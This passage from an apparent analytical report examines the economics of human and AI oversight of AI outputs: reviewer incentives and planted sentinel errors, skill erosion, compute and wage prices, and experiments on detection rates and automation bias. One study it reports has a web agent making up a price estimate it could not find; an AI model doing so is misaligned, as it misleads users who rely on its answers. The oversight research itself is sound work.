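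No sensible deployer would pay 500 per item for this, so it is more realistic to expect the reward to stay the same and effort to fall. Suppose the reward stays at 5. When the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer chooses full effort and catches every error. At a 10% error rate, the reviewer catches half of the errors, and 5% of finished items are wrong. At 1%, the reviewer catches only one error in twenty, but 0.95% of finished items are wrong. Improving the AI from 20% to 10% therefore makes the finished work worse, and improving it further makes the work better again. Results can be good even when the reviewer makes almost no effort, though in this example no AI with an error rate between zero and 20% does as well as the 20% AI with its fully attentive reviewer. That comparison overstates the reviewer's performance because it assumes that full effort finds every error.

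Yin and colleagues also prove that the required pay grows without bound as p approaches zero under every other payment rule that depends only on which items turned out to be right. Such rules include spot checks of ordinary items, bonuses for passing an accuracy threshold, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. For risk-neutral reviewers, the required pay grows at least in proportion to log(1/p). This lower bound is much weaker than 1/p, since it only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%.

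Their set-up takes the number of items as given, and the result depends on that assumption. Suppose that at an error rate of 0.1% the deployer pays 824 for a batch of 1,000 items, but only if all of them are right. A reviewer who keeps effort at 0.5 gets paid about 61% of the time, compared with 37% for one who approves everything unread, and 0.5 is the reviewer's best choice. The average pay is about 0.50 per item, and it stays there as the error rate p falls if the batch grows in proportion to 1/p. Large all-or-nothing batches can therefore avoid the explosion in cost. The practical flaw is that somebody has to know whether all 1,000 items are right, and a deployer who could find that out cheaply wouldn't need the reviewer.

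### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel items instead. The deployer deliberately makes the AI wrong in a small share of cases, ρ, and pays a bonus, b, whenever the reviewer corrects one. Since reviewers can't tell which items carry the bonus, they have a reason to look at all of them. In the example above, effort becomes e = ρb. With 5% sentinel items and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item. Neither calculation depends on the AI's error rate. The deployer still pays the 0.25 that makes looking worthwhile, but no longer pays extra because the AI is accurate.

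The planted output has to be wrong. The AI gets most ordinary test items with known answers right too, so a reviewer can pass them by approving everything.

Since effort depends only on the product ρb, a deployer might prefer to plant fewer items and pay a larger bonus for each. Planting 1% of items with a bonus of 50 gives the same effort and the same expected bonus as planting 5% with a bonus of 10. This works only for reviewers who don't mind risk. If a reviewer values a bonus at its square root, effort of 0.5 requires a bonus of 100 at a 5% rate and 2,500 at a 1% rate. The expected bonus per item then rises from 2.50 to 12.50.

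Besides the bonus, Yin and colleagues count fixed pay for every item a person reviews, including sentinels, and the cost of making each sentinel. The retailer with 1,600 refunds a day would need 84 sentinels a day to make up 5% of the queue. Reviewing them at $1.80 each adds about 9 cents to the cost of each real refund. If a sentinel takes $2 to prepare, that adds about 11 cents, and a $1 bonus for each of the 70% that reviewers catch adds about 4 cents. On these assumptions, sentinels cost about 24 cents per real refund, which is most of the 30 cents that careful review earned the retailer at a 2% error rate. They may still be worth using, because without them a reviewer could catch almost nothing.

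Sentinel pay makes reviewers' effort affordable, but a deployer that has completely solved the incentive problem may still find that errors are too rare to be worth looking for. In the simple example, paying 0.25 per item to catch half of the errors is worthwhile if an error costs more than 5 at a 10% error rate, 50 at 1% and 500 at 0.1%. This is much better than the last column of the table, but the threshold still rises in proportion to 1/p, as it does for any check with a fixed cost.

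Yin and colleagues tested their scheme by estimating statistics from labelled data in an American survey about politicians' messages and a set of protein measurements. It matched the precision of the alternatives with roughly 80% less budget on the survey and 70% less on the proteins. Part of these savings came from choosing which items to label. The tests also assumed that effort follows the formulas, so they provide little evidence of how paid reviewers would behave.

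### Whether reviewers can spot the sentinels

Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make a sentinel. The deployer can alter a correct AI output to introduce an error, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. It can also reuse past AI errors that people have already corrected. They argue that a reviewer should generally have to do the work of checking an output before recognising either kind. Mixing the two kinds makes sentinels harder to recognise.

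This seems right for an item that a reviewer sees once. But the supply of past errors shrinks as the AI improves. At a 2% error rate, the refund reviewers catch about 22 real errors a day, so supplying 84 sentinels a day would mean using each error nearly four times. At 0.2%, they catch about two a day, so the retailer would have to use each nearly forty times, and reviewers may start to remember them. Corrected errors are also mostly ones that reviewers can find, so a queue built from them would lack the kinds that reviewers habitually miss.

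Suppose reviewers come to recognise half of the sentinels on sight, perhaps from an old order date. They collect those bonuses without effort and have less reason to check the other items carefully. In the example with 5% sentinels and a bonus of 10, effort on the remaining items falls from 0.5 to about 0.26, and so does the detection rate for real errors. The share of sentinels caught rises from 50% to about 63%, so the deployer would see an improvement even though reviewers were catching about half as many real errors. The deployer could guard against this by having someone independent re-review a sample of ordinary items, but that would add to the cost.

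### Putting the errors where people can find them

Another remedy is to give reviewers queues in which errors are common. Knowledge at Wharton's summary recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable. The simple example suggests the gain could be very large. Suppose two AI systems are each wrong 1% of the time. The first system's errors are spread evenly, so accuracy pay costs 49.75 per item. The second makes all of its errors in a recognisable tenth of cases, where it is wrong 10% of the time. The deployer can leave the other nine-tenths unreviewed and pay 4.75 for each case in the risky tenth, or less than 0.48 averaged over all items. Both arrangements catch half of the errors.

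A good escalation signal has the same effect, because it raises the error rate among the cases that people review. The contracting paradox therefore mostly affects deployers who ask people to check everything or who don't know where the AI fails. It returns if the signal misses errors, because nobody reviews the cases it doesn't escalate.

### When AI makes careless work easier

Reviewers often have AI tools, which can make careful work more expensive even when they make the job easier. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI reduces the effort needed for acceptable work more than the effort needed for excellent work, based on evidence that AI tools help weaker performers most. An AI summary might have this effect if it lets a reviewer write a plausible sign-off without opening the file.

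In their model, careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds with probability q. The employer can see only the result and can't pay less than zero. To make careful work worthwhile, the wage for success must be at least

(cost of careful work − cost of careless work) / (1 − q).

Suppose careful work costs the worker 10, careless work costs 6, and careless work still earns the wage with probability q = 0.8. The wage must be at least 20 for the worker to have no reason to prefer careless work. AI then cuts the costs to 9 and 3. Both kinds of work are easier, but the gap between their costs has grown from 4 to 6, so the wage must rise to 30. At the old wage of 20, a worker using AI would gain 11 from careful work and an average of 13 from careless work.

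If success is worth 50 to the firm and the worker could get 8 elsewhere, the firm makes 30 from careful work before AI. With AI, it makes 20 from careful work or 29 from a low-paid job that requires only careless work, so it chooses the low-paid job. The worker's net gain also falls, from 10 to 8, so both sides are worse off even though the tool makes every kind of work easier. Fahn and colleagues find that AI use can still spread when workers are free to adopt it themselves. They describe the jobs that disappear as those that depend on discretion, verification and responsibility for quality, which is a fair description of careful review.

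Better AI can also raise the required wage by making careless work succeed more often. In the formula, if q rises from 0.8 to 0.95 and the original costs stay the same, the wage rises from 20 to 80. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find this effect in a model where people and AI do different parts of an investment project. They conclude that AI can raise both the pay of finance workers and the demand for them. Whether a reviewer gets higher pay or a worse job depends on whether the employer still thinks careful work is worth paying for.

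### Keeping the skill to review

Even a reviewer with a strong incentive to check an AI's work may have lost the skill to find its errors. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model how skill changes when a person works alongside AI that usually outperforms them. The AI fails with probability π, and the person then has to do the work alone. The firm chooses h, the share of the workflow routed through the person as hands-on work or deep review. Skill erodes at a rate γ when the person leaves the work to a functioning AI. It grows at a rate φ when the person is engaged, but in proportion to how often the AI fails, because failures provide the practice.

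Skill holds steady when learning equals erosion, φπh = γ(1 − h), which gives

h = γ / (φπ + γ).

Singh and colleagues use φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3 in an illustration. With these values, the person has to stay engaged in 57% of the work when the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time, and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. Taken literally, the formula would require a firm with a nearly perfect AI to route almost all of the work through people to keep them able to replace the AI. In *The Institutional Window*, Bauer (2026) applies the formula to occupations and gets 92% for radiology, assuming a 10% failure rate, and 75% for software development, assuming a 30% failure rate.

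The rise in the required share depends on what people learn when the AI is right. Singh and colleagues give a more general formula that allows for other kinds of learning. If people learn from exposure to a working AI and failures teach them nothing extra, the required share stays at γ/(φ + γ), or 37.5% with the same values, however reliable the AI becomes. How much people learn when the AI is right probably depends on how the review is designed. A radiologist who commits to a reading before seeing the AI's answer gets practice from every scan, while a clerk who clicks "approve" on each refund gets little. Singh and colleagues mention protocols like the radiologist's, along with work periods without AI and a minimum number of unaided cases before a worker may use it.

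Sentinels (planted errors) might also help a little here. If reviewers learn as much from correcting a planted error as from handling a real failure, adding sentinels at a 5% rate to the work of an AI that fails 1% of the time lowers the required share from 98% to 91%.

But Singh and colleagues prove that a firm never increases its workers' engagement, and usually reduces it, when it expects a more reliable AI in future. When the AI outperforms the worker, every hour of engagement lowers current output, and the only return in the basic model is a worker better able to take over when the AI next fails. In their example, the AI's current ability is 0.5. A firm that expects the AI to fail 35% of the time in the next period wants its workers to have a skill of about 0.25, and trains only the weaker ones. By the same formulas, a firm that expects a 30% failure rate trains nobody.

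Competition for staff may change this. Workers who can change jobs prefer ones that build their skills, so a firm that can't outbid its rivals on pay may attract them by offering more engagement, especially to the more skilled. But workers take their skills with them when they leave, and if they respond only weakly to such offers, the firm will offer less engagement than it would if its workers couldn't leave. An office that reviews refunds seems less likely to compete in this way than a hospital.

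The model covers failures that everybody notices, such as an outage or a case the AI declines. A reviewer mostly has to find failures that look like successes, and the skills needed for each may decay at different rates. The evidence on decay is thin. Singh and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had worked with AI. Bauer notes that later correspondence disputes whether AI caused the drop. If the decay is real, it would add to the problem Catalini and colleagues raise about future experts, because it would also affect people who are already trained.

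### Penalties, pride and mistaken beliefs

Accuracy pay is expensive partly because of the assumption that pay can't go below zero. Suppose the deployer could fine a reviewer 500 for every missed error when the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time. The reviewer would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would pay an average fine of 0.25 per item. Flat pay of 0.375 would cover both the fines and the effort, so the deployer's net cost would be 0.125, half the cost of the sentinel bonus. But the fine is 4,000 times the cost of the effort spent on one item, and few clerks could pay it. Losing a professional licence might work as a fine of that size, so the paradox should be weaker for doctors and auditors than for reviewers with little to lose.

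Professional pride could matter as much as money, but its effect depends on what reviewers are proud of. Satisfaction at catching an error works like a larger reward, so its effect also fades as errors become rare. A reviewer who gets enough satisfaction from doing the job properly will keep looking without a bonus, whatever the error rate, because that satisfaction doesn't depend on finding anything. Knowledge at Wharton's summary asserts that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when AI rarely fails. The models can't establish this claim about people's behaviour, because they leave pride out or treat it as a fixed minimum of effort.

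The models also assume that reviewers know how often the AI is wrong. With a reward of 50 and a true error rate of 1%, a reviewer who believes the rate is 0.5% puts in an effort of 0.25 instead of 0.5. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, study this kind of mistake in a model where people divide limited effort among projects. When people judge the AI correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result, because spending less effort on each project lets them complete more. When people overrate the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs about the AI, which helps most when workers overrate it.

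Under sentinel pay, reviewers' effort now depends on their opinion of the deployer rather than their opinion of the AI. If the deployer announces 5% sentinels but plants only 1%, reviewers working at an effort of 0.5 will earn one bonus per 200 items instead of one per 40. Once they notice, they will reduce their effort to 0.1 if the bonus is 10.

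## Price records: compute, model use and reviewers' pay

Whether a deployer should use a human reviewer or an AI monitor depends partly on what each costs. For the monitor, "the price of compute" can refer to two prices, which moved in opposite directions in 2026. The capability price (the price of getting a model to perform at a fixed level on a given task) kept falling fast, while the chip-hour price (the rent for one AI processor for one hour) rose. Most deployers buy model use by the token rather than renting chips, so the capability price is closer to what they pay.

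### What a fixed level of performance costs

The research group Epoch AI has the longest record. According to Roodman and Bye's summary of it, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

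That is a 725-fold drop, which is not typical. At 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Timing may partly explain the difference, because prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance. Roodman and Bye estimate that prices fall 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium before competition removes it.

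Emberson and Roodman (2026) give the full report in *The plunging price of thought*. According to a Portuguese account of it, Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they used five tests of mathematics, science and games, and at each date took the cheapest model that could reach a given score. They included both the price per token and the number of tokens each model used. The token count matters because a model that "reasons" at length can be cheap per token but expensive per answer.

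In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate a slower fall in the cost of reaching a fixed test score, roughly five- to tenfold a year. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on the test. Their main estimates leave out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one.

| Test | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% interval |
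|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

A factor below 1 would mean that prices rose, so the software figure is compatible with no fall at all. The software test is also the closest to the work agents do. Price falls also varied widely by quality. Within GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A deployer whose monitor already runs on a small, weak model should therefore expect prices to fall much more slowly than the headline rate.

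Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, broadly defined, and about a 1.4-fold fall to better hardware. Competition between providers accounts for some of the rest. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr objects that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may reflect a subsidy that could end rather than lower costs.

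### What a chip costs to rent

The chips are mostly Nvidia's. The H100 and H200 belong to its older Hopper generation, and the B200, B300 and GB300 belong to the newer Blackwell generation. The price-tracking firm Ornn collected data on the chips' rents, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in its newsletter (Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*). Two press accounts of these data give different figures. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives rent increases from January to October 2026 of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. The Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143%, 111% and 54%, respectively.

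One of the two reports may have confused two measures. The Russian report gives 9% and 143% as the smallest and largest rises in rent. Asianet Newsable gives the same numbers for how far rents are above the level they would have reached if chips had lost value evenly over six years. But Asianet's numbers don't fit if the depreciation line starts from January's rent, because a chip whose rent has risen 160% would then be more than 160% above the line. In both reports, H200 and B200 rents at least doubled and H100 rents rose by between a third and a half.

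The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes its own H100 rental price series, which goes back further. Its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly average of rents across many providers that gives the largest clouds the most weight. SemiAnalysis publishes the prices of longer contracts alongside this average.

| H100, dollars per hour | First quarter of 2025 | October 2025 | March 2026 |
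|---|---|---|---|
| Composite index | 3.60 | 2.84 | 2.80 |
| One-year contracts, middle half of prices | 1.80–2.10 | 1.45–1.95 | 2.00–2.70 |

The index stayed flat through March and did not reflect the rise in one-year contract prices. By April, the midpoint of those prices was about 40% above October's. H100s available without a contract had sold out in February. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* adds that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September 2026. Deployers may therefore have been unable to get a chip at the quoted price.

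By autumn, hourly rental prices for an H100 differed widely between sources. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised rate of $3.53. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius had just raised its on-demand rate from $3.85 to $4.50 for the H100 and from $7.15 to $8.50 for the B200. Comparing one source's January price with another's October price could therefore give a misleading trend.

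The rise was also uneven. Both H100 and B200 rents fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter. The B200 then peaked at $6.11 on 30 May and had fallen to $4.22 three weeks later, according to finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026). Most recently, contract prices for the B300 and GB300 eased 10% in November, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Elon Musk replied that prices were falling for blocks below about 5,000 chips and still rising significantly for large, well-networked ones. If so, rising prices now mainly affect companies that train and serve the largest models, and a firm that rents a few chips to run its own monitor may already be paying less.

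### Dearer chips and cheaper answers

The two trends are compatible because the chip cost of an answer is the chip-hour price divided by the number of answers the chip produces in an hour. If that price doubles, the chip cost per answer still falls as long as hourly output per chip more than doubles.

Newer hardware has done much to reduce the cost of each request. Epoch AI estimates that one GB300 can serve eight times as many agent requests at once as an H200, according to the Russian report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On that modelled estimate, if the GB300 cost twice as much to rent, each request would cost a quarter as much. In a check with the model Kimi K3, however, the GB300 delivered about half of its modelled throughput. If the H200 met its own estimate in full, each request would then cost half as much, not a quarter. The gain is larger when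 better software is included. SemiAnalysis estimates that, on the most demanding models, Blackwell chips produce 30 times as many tokens per second as Hopper chips did a year earlier. Epoch AI expects only about a 2.2-fold gain from the GB300 to its successor, Nvidia's Vera Rubin, so a further rise in rents would be harder to offset.

Chips stayed scarce despite this because people found more uses for them and each use got longer. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running whichever model scored best at the time rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In their example, the price falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much computation, so the bill rises tenfold. Agents add to the computation because they read files, call tools and retry. finanzen.at reports that Uber had spent its whole 2026 AI budget by April, after about 5,000 engineers took up Claude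 Code at $500 to $2,000 each per month. Bloomberg then reported a cap of $1,500 per employee per month.

A monitor that reads everything an agent does has more tokens to process when the agent's transcripts get longer. The cost of monitoring can therefore rise even while the price per token falls. This effect is separate from how much computation a given monitor design adds.

Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* argues that chip prices will rise toward the wages of the workers chips could replace. By its reasoning, an H100 that could run the equivalent of a human software engineer should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price in mid-2026. By the same logic, a chip that could replace a team of reviewers would rent for close to their wages, and AI monitoring would lose part of its price advantage over human review. The essay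 acknowledges that ten million extra engineers would lower the value of each. This effect would probably be stronger for reviewing than for engineering, because a firm needs only so many checks on a fixed number of refunds.

### What reviewers earn

Reviewers' pay has changed slowly by comparison. Employers pay about $36 an hour for office staff and $73 for professionals, including benefits, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Its Employment Cost Index shows that private employers' pay costs rose about 3.5% in the year to September 2025. Under Baumol's cost disease, the cost of careful reading would rise at roughly that rate.

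Experts cost more. In the Bureau's occupational survey for May 2024, the median lawyer earned $151,160 a year, or about $73 an hour before benefits. The survey reports only that the median for doctors was at least $239,200 a year, or $115 an hour.

Outsourced work is at the low end of the pay range. Billy Perrigo reported in TIME in January 2023 that workers in Nairobi took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and sexual text, which OpenAI used to build a safety filter. OpenAI's contracts with their employer, Sama, set a rate of $12.50 an hour. The break-even rule should use the contract rate, because that is what the buyer pays. At $12.50 an hour, a three-minute refund review costs about 63 cents instead of $1.80. If the outsourced reviewer caught the same 70% of errors, the review would pay for itself at error rates down to about 0.6% instead of 1.7%. A retailer with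 an accurate agent might therefore move its review work abroad before ending it.

### What a minute of pay buys

Dividing a reviewer's pay per minute by the price of one GPQA Diamond answer at the fixed 75% score shows roughly how many model answers cost as much as a minute of human review. The table uses the same pay at both dates because a few per cent of wage growth would not visibly change the result.

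| Reviewer | Cost per minute | Answers it buys, January 2025 | Answers it buys, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced, at the Nairobi contract rate | $0.21 | 0.7 | 520 |
| American office worker | $0.61 | 2 | 1,500 |
| American professional | $1.22 | 4 | 3,000 |
| American doctor, wages only | at least $1.92 | 6 | 4,800 |

By December 2026, a minute of the office worker's pay probably buys between 2,500 and 3,000 answers, if the price has kept falling 4.7-fold a year, the typical rate for older performance levels.

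This example is extreme, so it is unclear how far it generalises. Starting from the same two answers in January 2025, the figure would reach about 40 answers by December 2026 if model prices fell fivefold a year, 140 if they fell tenfold and 230 if they fell 13-fold. The true ratio for a given checking task could be anywhere in that range or outside it. Even at 40, model output would have become twenty times cheaper relative to a clerk's time in under two years.

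### Choosing between a person and a monitor

At a 1% error rate and a loss of $150 per error, human review of the refund agent costs $1.80 per refund and saves $1.05. A monitor that needs one model answer per refund, at the GPQA price, has to catch a fifth of the errors to pay for itself if the answer costs 30 cents, but only one in 3,750 if it costs $0.0004. Almost any working monitor would meet the lower threshold, even if the chip-hour price doubled.

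The human part of the monitor remains expensive. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of legitimate refunds and a person spends three minutes clearing each, the false alarms cost 1.8 cents per refund, about 45 times the cost of the model. A deployer in this position gains very little from a still cheaper model but could gain a good deal from one that raises fewer false alarms.

Chip scarcity matters more to a deployer who thinks a monitor has to be as capable as the newest agents. That deployer has to pay for the best available model, whose price has been rising. A check that costs 5 cents today would cost more than the reviewer's $1.80 in a little over three years if its cost tripled annually, and in about 15 months if it rose 18-fold a year. Neither pace is likely to last, but it is a mistake to budget for such a monitor as if AI will get 13 times cheaper every year.

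Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, can cost less than closed ones. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that the cheapest open-weight model of comparable ability completes a task for about a fifth of what a closed model costs. On rented chips, the price falls to between $0.12 and $0.35 per million output tokens, assuming the chips are always busy. A monitor that keeps its chip busy a tenth of the time costs about ten times as much per token.

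These prices don't measure how often a checker catches errors. A GPQA question has four options and a known answer, while a wrongly approved refund may look exactly like a correct one. Emberson and Roodman warn, according to Pplware, that companies may train models for the tests and that a good score is not the same as useful work. Equal scores are therefore weak evidence that models check work equally well. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary predicts that the price of finished work, which also includes retries, verification and the person who signs off, will fall much more slowly than the price of model use. GDPval's figures fit that prediction, since review and rework used up nearly all of the model's cost advantage.

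Wage records also don't measure how well people review. A minute of an office worker's time costs 61 cents whether the worker reads the claim or just clicks "approve", and a doctor's higher rate reflects training and scarcity at least as much as any skill at spotting a model's mistakes.

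## Experiments on human reviewers: time spent and errors caught

The refund example assumes that a reviewer spends three minutes on each refund and catches 70% of the errors. Researchers have measured both quantities for other kinds of checking and found detection rates from about 30% to about 80%. These rates seem to depend more on the kind of error than on how long people look.

### Minutes per item and errors caught

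*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments closest to reviewing an AI agent. In each of three studies, twelve employees of a large technology company checked Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser to look things up and place orders.

In one study, participants ran the agent and could correct it along the way. They asked it how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Most often, for six participants, the agent failed to find the child's price and made up an estimate. Three of them noticed, but none of those three worked out the right answer.

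In a later controlled study, each participant judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They saw the agent's ordinary record of its steps for four answers and a redesigned display for the other four. With the ordinary record, they took an average of 233 seconds per answer and judged 73% correctly. That percentage counts both wrong answers caught and right answers accepted. The published averages imply that participants using the ordinary record caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) and rejected two of the 24 right ones. With so few wrong answers, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 35% and 72%.

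Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a simpler task. They hired 2,784 people online to each check ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and knew which were wrong. Each check took 55 seconds on average. People caught 82% of the figures with a slip such as a wrong digit and 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31% of the figures that broke the definitions in the instructions. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who hadn't understood the definitions, and 79% of participants rejected it.

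A single detection rate therefore combines errors that are easy to catch with errors that are hard to catch. For the refund agent, a mistyped amount is probably easier to catch than a refund that breaks an obscure clause of the returns policy. If better models mostly stop making the mistakes that are easy to catch, the reviewers' detection rate will fall even if they work as carefully as before.

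Review time is a weak indicator of whether a particular check worked. Beck and colleagues' participants spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, and about as long on items they misjudged as on those they judged correctly. Participants who took longer over the whole task did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences.

The table puts these measurements into the break-even rule, using the retailer's cost of $36 an hour and an error rate of 2%.

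| Check | Time per item | Errors caught | Cost per item | Loss per error above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund review, as assumed earlier | 180 seconds | 70% | $1.80 | $129 |
| Web agent's answer | 233 seconds | 54% | $2.33 | $215 |
| Emissions figure with a wrong digit | 55 seconds | 82% | $0.55 | $34 |
| Emissions figure from the wrong cell | 55 seconds | 77% | $0.55 | $36 |
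| Emissions figure that breaks a definition | 55 seconds | 31% | $0.55 | $89 |

Based on the web agent's figures, review would cost a retailer that loses $150 per error more than it saves. The table also probably overstates reviewers' performance, because around half of the items in both experiments were wrong. People would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in a queue where 2% of items are wrong.

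### When errors are rare

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in baggage screening and in reading medical images. People who rarely see a target seem to want more evidence before reporting one. This problem is separate from the weak financial incentive to look for rare errors.

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

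Hiring several reviewers and going by the majority does not solve this. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability p, a majority catches it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

which is lower than p whenever p is below one half. At a detection rate of 49%, seven reviewers voting independently would catch about 48% of the errors, at seven times the cost. Epping and colleagues found the same pattern in the students' data, where larger groups missed more of the rare cells. Acting on any single reviewer's flag would catch more errors, but would also add together everyone's false alarms.

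They then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images. A third of all the images participants saw had known answers. These gave immediate feedback, much as sentinel items would, and determined the prizes. For some participants 20% of these feedback images were cancerous, and for others 50% were. Balanced feedback reduced misses on the ordinary images but raised false alarms. It seems to have made people more willing to answer "cancerous" but no better at distinguishing cancerous cells from normal ones.

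That can still be worthwhile. The refund retailer saves $150 for each extra error caught and pays about $1.80 for a second look at each false alarm. If the second look is enough to resolve each false alarm, the retailer gains as long as each extra error caught brings fewer than 83 extra false alarms. The feedback items are a bigger expense. Adding one for every two ordinary refunds would raise the cost of review from $1.80 to $2.70 per refund, and at a 2% error rate the reviewer would have to catch 90% of errors to cover that cost. A deployer would want to use far fewer feedback items, but Epping and colleagues did not test whether a smaller share works.

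Their best results came from asking people how likely it was that a cell was cancerous, instead of asking for a yes or no. They corrected each stated probability, p, to a new value, f, with the formula

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β.

Here α stretches or compresses the judgements and β shifts them all up or down. Epping and colleagues estimated both numbers from the images with known answers. They corrected each person's judgements, averaged nine people per image, and then corrected the averages. With the unbalanced feedback, this method missed about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of the others. Combining nine yes-or-no votes instead missed 28%. Correcting only the individuals' judgements made things worse, with the corrected individuals missing nearly 60%. The gain therefore depends on correcting the group's average.

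At $1.80 per review and a 2% error rate, nine reviews per item would pay for themselves only if an error cost more than about $890, even with a 91% detection rate. The method may therefore suit medical images better than refunds. None of these experiments tested targets rarer than one in ten, so we don't know how far detection falls at 2% or 1%.

### Accepting the machine's wrong answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias may look at evidence that the AI is wrong and still accept its output.

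*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations had no deliberate errors ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other half. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those cases was about 37 points lower.

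The trial had no group without AI advice, so some of this gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. Either way, the training did not make the doctors reliable at catching the AI's errors. Experience doesn't seem to be enough either. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on mammograms in which wrong suggestions cut even very experienced radiologists' accuracy from 82% to 46%.

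Other studies find less automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine hired people through Amazon's crowdwork platform for tasks they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as predicting whether an offender would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Some of the reported bias may therefore come from people putting in little effort so they can finish quickly. The doctors in Pakistan are a counterexample, though they worked on written cases, which differ from treating patients.

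In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were more favourable to AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate overall. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. A deployer could try to recruit sceptical reviewers, but it would have to pay for clearing more false alarms.

### When a reviewer lowers accuracy

A reviewer with the final say can miss errors, and can also make results worse by overturning correct answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

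The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
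| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

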